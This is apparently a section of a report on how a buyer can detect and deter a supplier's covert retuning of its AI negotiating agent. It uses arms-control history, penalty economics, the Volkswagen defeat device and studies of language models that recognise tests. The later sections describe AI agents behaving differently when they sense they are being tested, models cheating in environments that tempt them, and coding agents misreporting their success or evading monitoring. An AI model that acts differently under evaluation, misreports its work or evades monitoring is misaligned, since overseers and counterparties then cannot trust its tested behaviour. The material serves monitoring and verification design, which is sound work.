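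Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which bring back the situation before the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Restorative measures deter poorly because the violator gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if caught. A refund has this weakness in the parts market, because a seller that only has to return the overcharge when the buyer catches it can never lose money by retuning its agent.

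Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* considers a government that is free to choose how much to spend on catching offenders and how severely to punish them, and that tries to minimise the combined cost of crime, policing and punishment. If offenders care only about their average gain, the government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter just as many for less money. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with showing that the best fine for such offenders equals their entire wealth.

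By this reasoning, if the penalty were $1 million instead of $40,000, the buyer could test once every 800 days instead of every 32, which would cut its testing costs from $11,400 a year to less than $500. But the government Becker describes has courts and police to collect the fine, and even then, he noted, juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. Iklé's question fits rivals better, because two companies can use the courts only for what their contract covers, and two governments may have no court at all.

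### What followed detected arms-control violations

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory. American officials thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal radar, because they were almost certain to detect one. The Soviet Union built one anyway near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border, and the United States discovered it in 1983. *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) concludes that Soviet leaders had assumed they could tolerate the American response. Two American administrations insisted for six years that the radar be removed, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy it.

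This was the only one of the four cases in their study in which the violator gave way peacefully. The others were German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991 and North Korea's nuclear programme. In these cases the violator generally cared more about the outcome than the governments meant to enforce the agreement. For example, Britain and France had tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles by 1927, and several members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume normal trade with Iraq.

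Koch and colleagues chose only cases in which a violation had occurred, so their study cannot show how often the fear of a response prevented one. They defend this choice by saying that arms agreements nobody has violated are rare. Their cases do show that a violator can avoid consequences for years after being detected. More recently, in four successive annual reports from 2014 to 2017, the US State Department found Russia to be violating the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, according to Russia Matters. In 2015 the Obama administration was considering economic and military responses, but Koch and colleagues found no public sign that it carried any out.

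### Where the penalty comes from

The parts buyer can penalize the seller for a detected retuning in four ways. They differ in whom the buyer has to convince, how soon the seller incurs the loss and how large the loss can be.

| Source of the penalty | Who must believe the finding | When the seller feels it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | a court or arbitrator | after months or years | the buyer's loss and the seller's wealth |
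| End of the agreement | the buyer | when the buyer can switch supplier | what the seller would still have earned |
| Retaliation | the buyer | within days | the harm the buyer is willing to suffer |
| Loss of reputation | other customers | as the news spreads | how much they care and how long they remember |

Contract damages come closest to Becker's fine, but American courts regard them as compensation for a loss rather than a way to deter breach. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quotes a standard statement of the rule, under which the parties may agree on a sum in advance if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. A court will not enforce an unreasonably large sum.

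In the running example, a retuned agent costs the buyer $2,000 a day, $1,000 from the overcharge and $1,000 from plans that went wrong. The $40,000 penalty would probably be upheld, since a retuning that lasts 40 days costs the buyer $80,000. A flat penalty of $1 million would be hard to defend against a seller that had retuned its agent for a week and cost the buyer $14,000. The parties could instead agree on a penalty equal to the full daily loss of $2,000 for each day since the last clean round of tests, so that the buyer doesn't have to prove when the change began.

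**Ending the agreement** requires no judge. But the buyer in this example dropped its second supplier because it trusted the seller's announcement, so it cannot leave immediately. Iklé foresaw that governments might be similarly reluctant to endanger a promising long-term policy to punish a single evasion. Another drawback, shown by Becker's analysis, is that most punishments other than fines also hurt the party that imposes them or the rest of society, whereas a fine moves money from one party to another. A buyer that wants the seller to fear losing its business should keep a second supplier ready, even if that supplier charges slightly more.

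**Retaliation** can begin as soon as the buyer is convinced. The buyer could offer $95 again on every order, but that mostly restores the haggling from before the announcement. It might punish the seller by sending its orders to a more expensive competitor for six months. Iklé thought governments could deter violations only if they were visibly ready to make such sacrifices, by spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of military competition. Retaliation in kind may also be unattractive. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding an arsenal it had given up in 1969. A buyer that secretly retuned its own agent in revenge would likewise break its own promises.

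**Loss of reputation** depends on people outside the dispute. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. If the seller raised the minimum price for only one buyer, its other customers have lost nothing and may not care either. Iklé also considered world opinion weak because people forget quickly.

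### What a continuing agreement is worth

The end of the agreement is the easiest of these losses to calculate. The following condition was derived for this report and is not a published result. Let v be what an honest seller earns each day from the agreement, beyond what it could earn by selling the parts elsewhere. The symbol r, which earlier meant the number of test rounds a day, now stands for the chance per day that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason. The penalty P now covers every loss except the loss of the agreement itself.

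An honest seller expects the agreement to last another 1/r days, so it is worth v/r. A seller with a retuned agent earns v + g a day, but the agreement ends at the higher rate r + h, and the seller pays P if detection is what ends it. Its expected payoff is

(v + g − hP)/(r + h)

This is no more than v/r when

h ≥ g/(P + v/r)

So the value of the agreement in effect adds to the penalty. With r = 0.01, the agreement lasts another 100 days on average. The table uses g = $1,000 a day and d = 0.8. Its last column shows how often the buyer would have to test if losing the agreement were the only penalty.

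| Seller's daily earnings from the agreement (v) | Value of the agreement (v/r) | Longest average delay that deters | Days between rounds, P = $40,000 | Days between rounds, P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 40 days | 32 | no rate is enough |
| $200 | $20,000 | 60 days | 48 | 16 |
| $500 | $50,000 | 90 days | 72 | 40 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 140 days | 112 | 80 |

If the agreement earns the seller $500 a day, or $2 a part, the threat of losing it adds $50,000 to the $40,000 penalty, so it deters the seller slightly more than the penalty does. This assumes that the buyer always leaves after catching the seller. If the seller thinks the buyer is only 50% likely to leave, the threat adds $25,000, and the buyer has to test every 52 days instead of every 72.

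The buyer could also make the agreement more valuable by paying more. But an extra dollar a part would cost it $250 a day, and testing less often would save it only about $3 a day.

The agreement deters the seller less as a known end date approaches. Suppose the contract expires on a fixed date and nothing else will end it sooner. With v = $500, the seller has $50,000 to lose when 100 days remain, $25,000 when 50 remain and nothing on the last day. To keep deterring the seller, the buyer has to shorten the average interval between rounds from 72 days to 52 and finally to 32.

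If the buyer runs one round of tests every 72 days, the seller's best plan is to stay honest until about 67 days before the contract ends and then retune the agent. If it retuned sooner, the buyer might catch it and end the contract, and the seller would also lose the chance to overcharge in the last weeks. The buyer could prevent this by renewing the contract well before it expires. It could also require a $50,000 deposit that the seller gets back only after the final round of tests, and only if it has not been caught.

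### Proving the change to somebody else

The buyer's tests may convince the buyer but not a court or another customer, because the price table comes from a company that wants money from the seller. Outsiders also cannot tell how many rounds the buyer ran before it got that result. With a false-alarm probability of 0.05, a buyer that tests an unchanged agent 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one alarm. The sealed schedule described in the previous section would also help here, because it fixes the number and dates of the rounds in advance.

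Iklé wrote that evidence of a violation had to seem "authoritative and impartial" to the public. The Reagan administration's evidence did not when it made its "Yellow Rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, many friendly governments concluded that they could not trust the United States to get its evidence right. He adds that they must also have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A buyer that makes one weak accusation may likewise find its next one ignored, even if it is true.

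The seller can also admit that the agent changed but call the change a harmless update. If an arbitrator accepts this excuse half the time, a contractual penalty of $40,000 is worth only $20,000 as a deterrent. It would then take a round of testing every 16 days to deter a seller that has no valuable agreement to lose. A seller that expects to need the excuse can raise its price on the same day it releases a real security patch.

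The seller can less easily blame a harmless update if the buyer tests prices instead of text, because such an update is unlikely to explain a $4 rise that a second round of tests confirms. The contract can also require the seller to announce every update. The buyer can then take a new baseline after each one, and any unannounced update is a breach, whatever its purpose.

In arms control, monitoring means collecting data, and verification means judging whether a party has complied. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains this distinction and recommends that a monitoring and verification regime also include ways to consult, clarify and settle disputes. The parts firms could write a similar procedure into their contract, agreeing on the negotiation scripts, the threshold for an alarm and a neutral firm to run the confirming round. If that round also flagged the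 agent, the seller would have to show the neutral firm its agent's instructions and a record of changes to them. This contract procedure is a suggestion, not an established practice.

Consultation needs a deadline, because a dishonest seller earns another $1,000 for each day of talks. The United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent commission to handle questions about compliance. Roberts quotes an American defense secretary who called it "a diplomatic carpet" under which Soviet violations could be swept.

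The contract must also state what happens if the seller refuses to show its records. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and did not account for its banned weapons, and the belief that it still had large stockpiles helped bring on the 2003 invasion. The coalition then found that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of the weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 war. A seller that keeps its agent's instructions secret for ordinary commercial reasons could also look guilty, so it needs somebody it trusts to read them without passing them to the buyer.

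### Invented findings and the cost of honesty

A buyer might also exaggerate or invent a result to collect the penalty, demand a discount or damage a competitor. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, assume that their inspector gains nothing from fines, and point out that this removes any motive to use fines to extract money. For the parts firms, letting the buyer keep the penalty gives it more reason to test, but also a reason to invent a finding. Paying the penalty to a third party removes that reason, but the buyer may still be tempted to use the threat of an accusation in price talks.

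False accusations make honesty less valuable, and a seller with less to lose is harder to deter. Let f be the daily chance that an honest seller loses the agreement and pays P because of a false accusation, whether by mistake or by design. Extending the derivation above gives the condition

(h − f)(P + v/r) ≥ g(1 + f/r)

where h includes every accusation against a retuned agent. An invented accusation is equally likely against an honest seller and a dishonest one, so it raises h and f by the same amount. The left side stays the same and the right side grows. The next table applies this to an agreement worth $500 a day to the seller, with P = $40,000.

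| Accusations against an honest seller | Days between rounds needed | Value of the agreement to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | $50,000 |
| After any single false alarm | 62 | $43,300 |
| After any single false alarm, plus one invented finding every 500 days | 52 | $29,400 |
| Only after two false alarms in a row | 57 | $49,600 |

A buyer known for inventing findings has to test more often, and the seller would probably ask it for a higher price. Requiring a second alarm before the buyer acts gives an honest seller back almost all the value of the agreement, and costs the buyer only about $2 a day more than acting on a single alarm. The second alarm protects the seller from false alarms that occur by chance, but a neutral firm has to run the confirming round to protect the seller from invented findings.

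### Lower penalties for owning up

Sometimes a seller discovers a change it never intended, such as a faulty update that has raised the minimum price. If the penalty for admitting the change is as high as the penalty for hiding it, the seller has little reason to admit it. The published version of *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models a firm that can fall out of compliance despite its best efforts. The firm always knows whether it complies and reports this to an inspector. The inspector can verify the report only by paying for an inspection, and can impose fines up to the point where the firm would rather leave the relationship.

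The best arrangement for the inspector has two phases. In the monitoring phase, which lasts while the firm reports that it complies, the firm pays no fines and the inspector visits at regular intervals. When the firm reports a lapse, it enters the penalty phase. It pays a lump sum immediately and a steady fine until it complies again, and the inspector stops visiting because the firm has admitted the problem. If a visit reveals a concealed lapse, the firm pays the largest possible fine.

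A firm that has just lapsed may be tempted to say nothing and hope to recover before the next visit. To cancel the advantage of waiting, the lump sum a firm pays for reporting a lapse rises with the time since the last visit. A firm that reports soon after a visit pays relatively little, but one that waits until just before the next visit loses as much as if the inspector had caught the lapse.

The inspector keeps paying for visits even though it knows that the reports are true, because the firm knows when each visit is due. If the inspector skipped one, the firm would conclude that nobody was watching and stop making an effort, and the inspector would lose more than the visit costs. If the dates were random, the firm would not notice a skipped visit, so random dates help only an inspector that can commit in advance to making its visits.

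Achim and Knoepfle compare their result with a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for firms that promptly disclose their own violations. They also use Boeing to show what can happen when an inspector relies on reports without checking enough of them. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. A congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the aviation regulator.

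Regular visits work in this model only because a firm that stops complying tends to stay that way for a while. If firms could move in and out of compliance very quickly, the inspector would have to visit so often that its costs would grow without limit. The parts seller can restore its old price in a minute, so regular visits would not suit the buyer.

The derivation above also shows how much the buyer can charge the seller for admitting a change. Suppose the seller notices an accidental $4 rise, the agreement earns it $500 a day, and the buyer tests every 60 days on average. Ignoring false alarms, staying quiet and keeping the higher price is worth about $41,400 to the seller. Correcting the price and keeping the agreement is worth $50,000, so the seller prefers to admit the change if the charge is below about $8,600. If the buyer demanded the full $40,000, the seller would hide the change.

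If the charge for an admission is low, the seller could raise the price deliberately, collect $50,000 over 50 days and then report an accident. The buyer could make the charge rise with the time since the last clean round, as in Achim and Knoepfle's model. But unlike the firm in that model, the seller can quietly restore the old price and report nothing, which costs less than any charge for an admission. The buyer would then pay the correct price again without learning that it had been overcharged. To make an admission the better choice for the seller, the contract would have to let an auditor check the agent's past instructions as well as its current ones.

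## Changes that tests do not show

All the testing frequencies calculated so far assume that each round gives the buyer a new, independent chance to catch the seller. With d = 0.8, five rounds would all miss a retuned agent only about once in 3,000 cases. But the average detection probability would also be 0.8 if the tests always caught four of five equally common kinds of retuning and never caught the fifth. One retuning in five would then go undetected, however many rounds the buyer ran.

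### How far a blind spot limits deterrence

The condition below extends the calculation in the previous section. Neither is a published result. Let k be the share of retunings that the tests can detect, and suppose the seller does not know whether its own retuning is one of them. As before, g is the seller's gain per day, P is the penalty, and r is the chance per day that the agreement ends for an unrelated reason. The detection rate h now applies only to retunings the tests can detect. For now, the agreement is worth no more to an honest seller than what it could earn elsewhere.

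A visible retuning is worth (g − hP)/(r + h) to the seller on average. An invisible one lasts until the agreement ends, so it is worth g/r. Retuning does not pay when

k(g − hP)/(r + h) + (1 − k)g/r ≤ 0

which is the same as

h ≥ g/(kP − (1 − k)g/r)

If the tests can see everything, k is 1 and this is the earlier condition hP ≥ g. As k falls, the denominator shrinks, and once it reaches zero no detection rate is high enough. No frequency of testing therefore deters the seller unless

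P ≥ ((1 − k)/k) × (g/r)

With r = 0.01, an invisible retuning earns the seller $1,000 a day for an average of 100 days, or $100,000. If the penalty is $40,000, k must exceed about 0.71. The table assumes that a round costs $1,000 and catches a visible retuning with probability 0.8.

| Share of retunings the tests can see (k) | Detection rate needed per day | Days between rounds | Cost of tests per day |
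|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 32 | $31 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 21 | $48 |
| 0.8 | 0.083 | 9.6 | $104 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 4 | $250 |
| 0.71 or less | no rate is enough | – | – |

A larger penalty helps, but it has to grow quickly as the share of retunings that the tests can detect falls. It must be at least $100,000 if the tests can detect half of all retunings, and at least $400,000 if they can detect one in five. The value of the agreement counts towards the penalty here too. If the agreement earns an honest seller $500 a day, k has to exceed only 0.53.

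A seller also learns from each day without an accusation. Suppose k is 0.8 and the buyer tests just often enough to deter. A seller that retunes anyway and is not accused for 27 days can put the probability that its change is invisible at 0.7. From then on, each day of retuning is profitable on average, so deterrence has to work before the retuning starts. Similarly, if a seller's faulty update raised the price by accident and the seller discovers the fault after a month without an accusation, it has less reason to admit the fault than it would have had on the first day.

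If the seller knows that its change is in the blind spot, testing does not deter it, because it can expect to earn the full $100,000 whatever the penalty is and however often the buyer tests. Deterrence depends on the seller's belief about k, so a buyer that publishes how often it tests still has good reason to keep the content of the tests secret.

The buyer does not know k either. It could estimate k by setting up its own agent, planting changes and counting how many its tests find. If the tests found all nine of nine planted changes, the buyer could be 95% confident that k was above 0.71. But this holds only if the seller picks its retuning the way the people planting changes did, and a seller that has thought about the tests won't, so the estimate is better treated as an upper limit.

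### Where blind spots come from

Some agents behave differently only when a lot of money is involved, like the one that asks for an extra $4 per part only on orders above $1 million. One such order of 10,000 parts would earn the agent's owner an extra $40,000, as much as the penalty.

Other situations are too risky or disruptive to stage. A seller's agent might keep to its $100 minimum in normal weeks but demand more when the buyer has almost run out of parts. To test this under real conditions, the buyer would have to let its stock run down and risk stopping its own production. Similarly, two governments could not reasonably create a real crisis to test how each other's agents behave in one.

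The agent, or the system around it, may also recognise a test. The problem has no complete solution in theory, because no finite set of tests can rule out a changed response to an untested message.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of tests missing how a product behaves in normal use. The company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that fully turned on the emissions controls only during a test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

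Regulators were testing throughout this time. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two programmes that checked cars after production. Manufacturers ran one, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the other at its own laboratory, on a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither indicated a problem. The software recognised a test from inputs such as steering wheel position and engine running time. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The standard procedure therefore had zero probability of detecting this change, even if it had been repeated on thousands of cars.

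A small study outside the laboratory exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had seen reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They measured the exhaust during ordinary driving as well as on rollers. Some of the emissions were far above the American standards, but the BMW was able to meet them, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could comply on the road.

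The study showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen first told regulators that a software problem was responsible and that a voluntary recall would fix it. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that the company admitted the truth in September 2015, when the EPA and its Californian counterpart demanded an explanation. This was more than a year after the researchers had reported. Even then the regulators did not know all the models affected. In November 2015 the EPA accused the company over larger diesel engines from model years 2014 to 2016, and Volkswagen officials then disclosed that the device had been in all its American models with those engines since 2009.

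Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, or about $7,300 a car, not counting its other settlements. Carmakers already knew such software could be expensive, since Honda had paid $267 million in a similar case in 1998 and the EPA had accused Volkswagen itself of using a defeat device in 1973. The prospect of a large penalty did not deter Volkswagen, perhaps because it expected the tests to keep missing the software.

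The parts buyer cannot copy the on-road study exactly, because an AI agent stays on its owner's servers and every message to it goes through the owner's systems. A carmaker loses control of a car once it is sold, and anyone can then drive it with measuring equipment on board. The buyer's closest substitute for a road test is to observe how the agent handles the buyer's real orders.

### Agents that recognise a test

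A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test. Of these, 413 did and the rest came from real use. The ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues also report that Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.95 in 2025 for transcripts of agents at work.

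The agent is, in effect, trying to detect whether the buyer is testing it. If its scores for tests and for real dealings followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 would let it recognise about 54% of tests while mistaking 5% of real dealings for tests. If the retuned agent charged the old price whenever it suspected a test, the buyer's 25 trial negotiations would show an average rise of about $1.86 instead of $4, and the buyer's chance of detecting the change would fall from 0.80 to about 0.31. The buyer would need roughly 116 trial negotiations to restore it to 0.80.

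If the agent guesses independently whether each negotiation is a trial, testing is expensive, but some trials will still show the new price. If it has learned what this buyer's trial orders look like, it will recognise all of them, and running more of the same kind will not reveal the change.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding comes from a group called Neo Research, and the models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This matters to a buyer because a seller can download an open model and retune it.

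*EvalDetectBench* measures only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed.

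Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding such awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

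Anthropic's own audits also suggest that recognising a test can affect what a model does, but they do not show in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes investigators reading the model's internal states during audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they connected the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema reasonably objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, this belief changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

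In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated aim was correct and substantially lowered it if the aim was wrong.

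This suggests that hiding the aim of a trial negotiation may matter more to the buyer than hiding that it is a trial. A negotiation that seems to be about delivery dates could still reveal the seller's minimum price. It also means that test recognition can cause false alarms as well as misses, since an honest seller's agent may behave oddly in a test it misunderstands. None of these studies involved an owner that wanted its agent to pass a rival's tests, so they cannot show how large the effect would be if the owner tried to increase it.

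### Ordinary-looking tests and fresh ones

One response is to send only queries that look like ordinary traffic. The rank-based test described earlier does this by taking its prompts from real conversations and sending each one once. The test's sensitivity then depends on what that traffic contains. For a Gemma model quantised to 4 bits, the average detection probability was 0.39 with general conversations but 0.14 with programming tasks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

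The main drawback of disguising the tests is delay. If the parts buyer spreads its 25 trial negotiations over ten days so that they blend in with its normal orders, the seller keeps its gain for about ten days longer before the verdict, and the buyer has to start a round every 24 days instead of every 32. That raises the cost of testing from $31 to about $42 a day, plus the price of any unneeded parts it buys.

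Even well-disguised tests have a fixed blind spot if the buyer repeats them. The fish vendors in Chile learned how inspectors searched, and the EPA responded to Volkswagen by warning manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. Suppose the buyer designs new tests for every round, and each set has a 0.8 chance of being able to reveal the seller's retuning, independent of the earlier sets. No retuning then stays hidden forever. The chance of detection in one round is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so a round every 26 days is enough, compared with every 9.6 days when the buyer repeats the same tests and k = 0.8. New tests are therefore worthwhile if they add less than about $1,670 to the cost of a round.

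Two things limit this gain. First, a new test has no record from before the change to compare with. The buyer could solve that by preparing a large stock of tests at the start, running them all once while it still trusts the agent, and reusing each only once. But it would have to pay for the whole stock in advance, and an announced update from the seller would make the old records useless. Second, new tests may miss the same changes as the old ones. For example, testing a hundred different ways of ordering 50 bolts would not show a change in how the agent handles million-dollar orders.

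### Real dealings and real stakes

Records of real dealings are attractive as evidence because the tester doesn't have to make the dealings look real. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people had used AI agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs in 2% of sessions, a tester would need around 150 sessions, and most buyers have that many invoices to examine.

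Developers can also test a new model by replaying their customers' recent conversations, as *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes. Outsiders have no access to those conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined whether public ones would do instead. They took about 100,000 conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and counted 19 kinds of bad behaviour. On average, the rates were within a factor of about three of those in real use. But for the six kinds most connected with agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Bad behaviour by a rival's bargaining agent is probably closer to those six kinds.

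The parts buyer's own past negotiations with this seller are better evidence than public data. Their main drawback is that the buyer can see a higher price only after paying it. Real prices also move for honest reasons, such as the cost of steel, and the buyer has no control group like the BMW that the West Virginia researchers used for comparison.

Buyers also have few price records for their largest orders. If a buyer places one million-dollar order a year, a test with the usual 5% false-alarm probability has only about a 13% chance of detecting a $4 rise from that single price. The seller gains $40,000 by raising the price, so the penalty would have to be about $317,000 to deter it. If twenty-five customers pooled the prices of their large orders, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise within a year, as long as the seller had raised the price for all of them. However, competing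 manufacturers that share what they pay a supplier may break competition law.

The buyer can also create realistic stakes by placing large orders. It uses 250 parts a day, so it would use up an order of 10,000 in 40 days. Each order would add about $4,400 in interest, at 8%, on the money tied up in stock, plus storage. If the buyer did this all year, it would have nine large orders to judge by and a 44% chance of detecting the rise. Before storage, each observation would cost about 110 times as much as a $40 trial negotiation in the running example.

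The buyer cannot easily establish whether a staged dealing is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of how well a model can distinguish tests from real use must itself be checked against data from real use. The buyer can do a limited version of this check by comparing prices from its trial negotiations with prices on similar real orders. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the agent treats trials and real orders differently, and the buyer knows that its trials miss some of the agent's real behaviour, though not why.

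The buyer would need less testing of every kind if a neutral firm kept the agent and controlled changes to it, or if the seller could prove cryptographically which model produced each reply.
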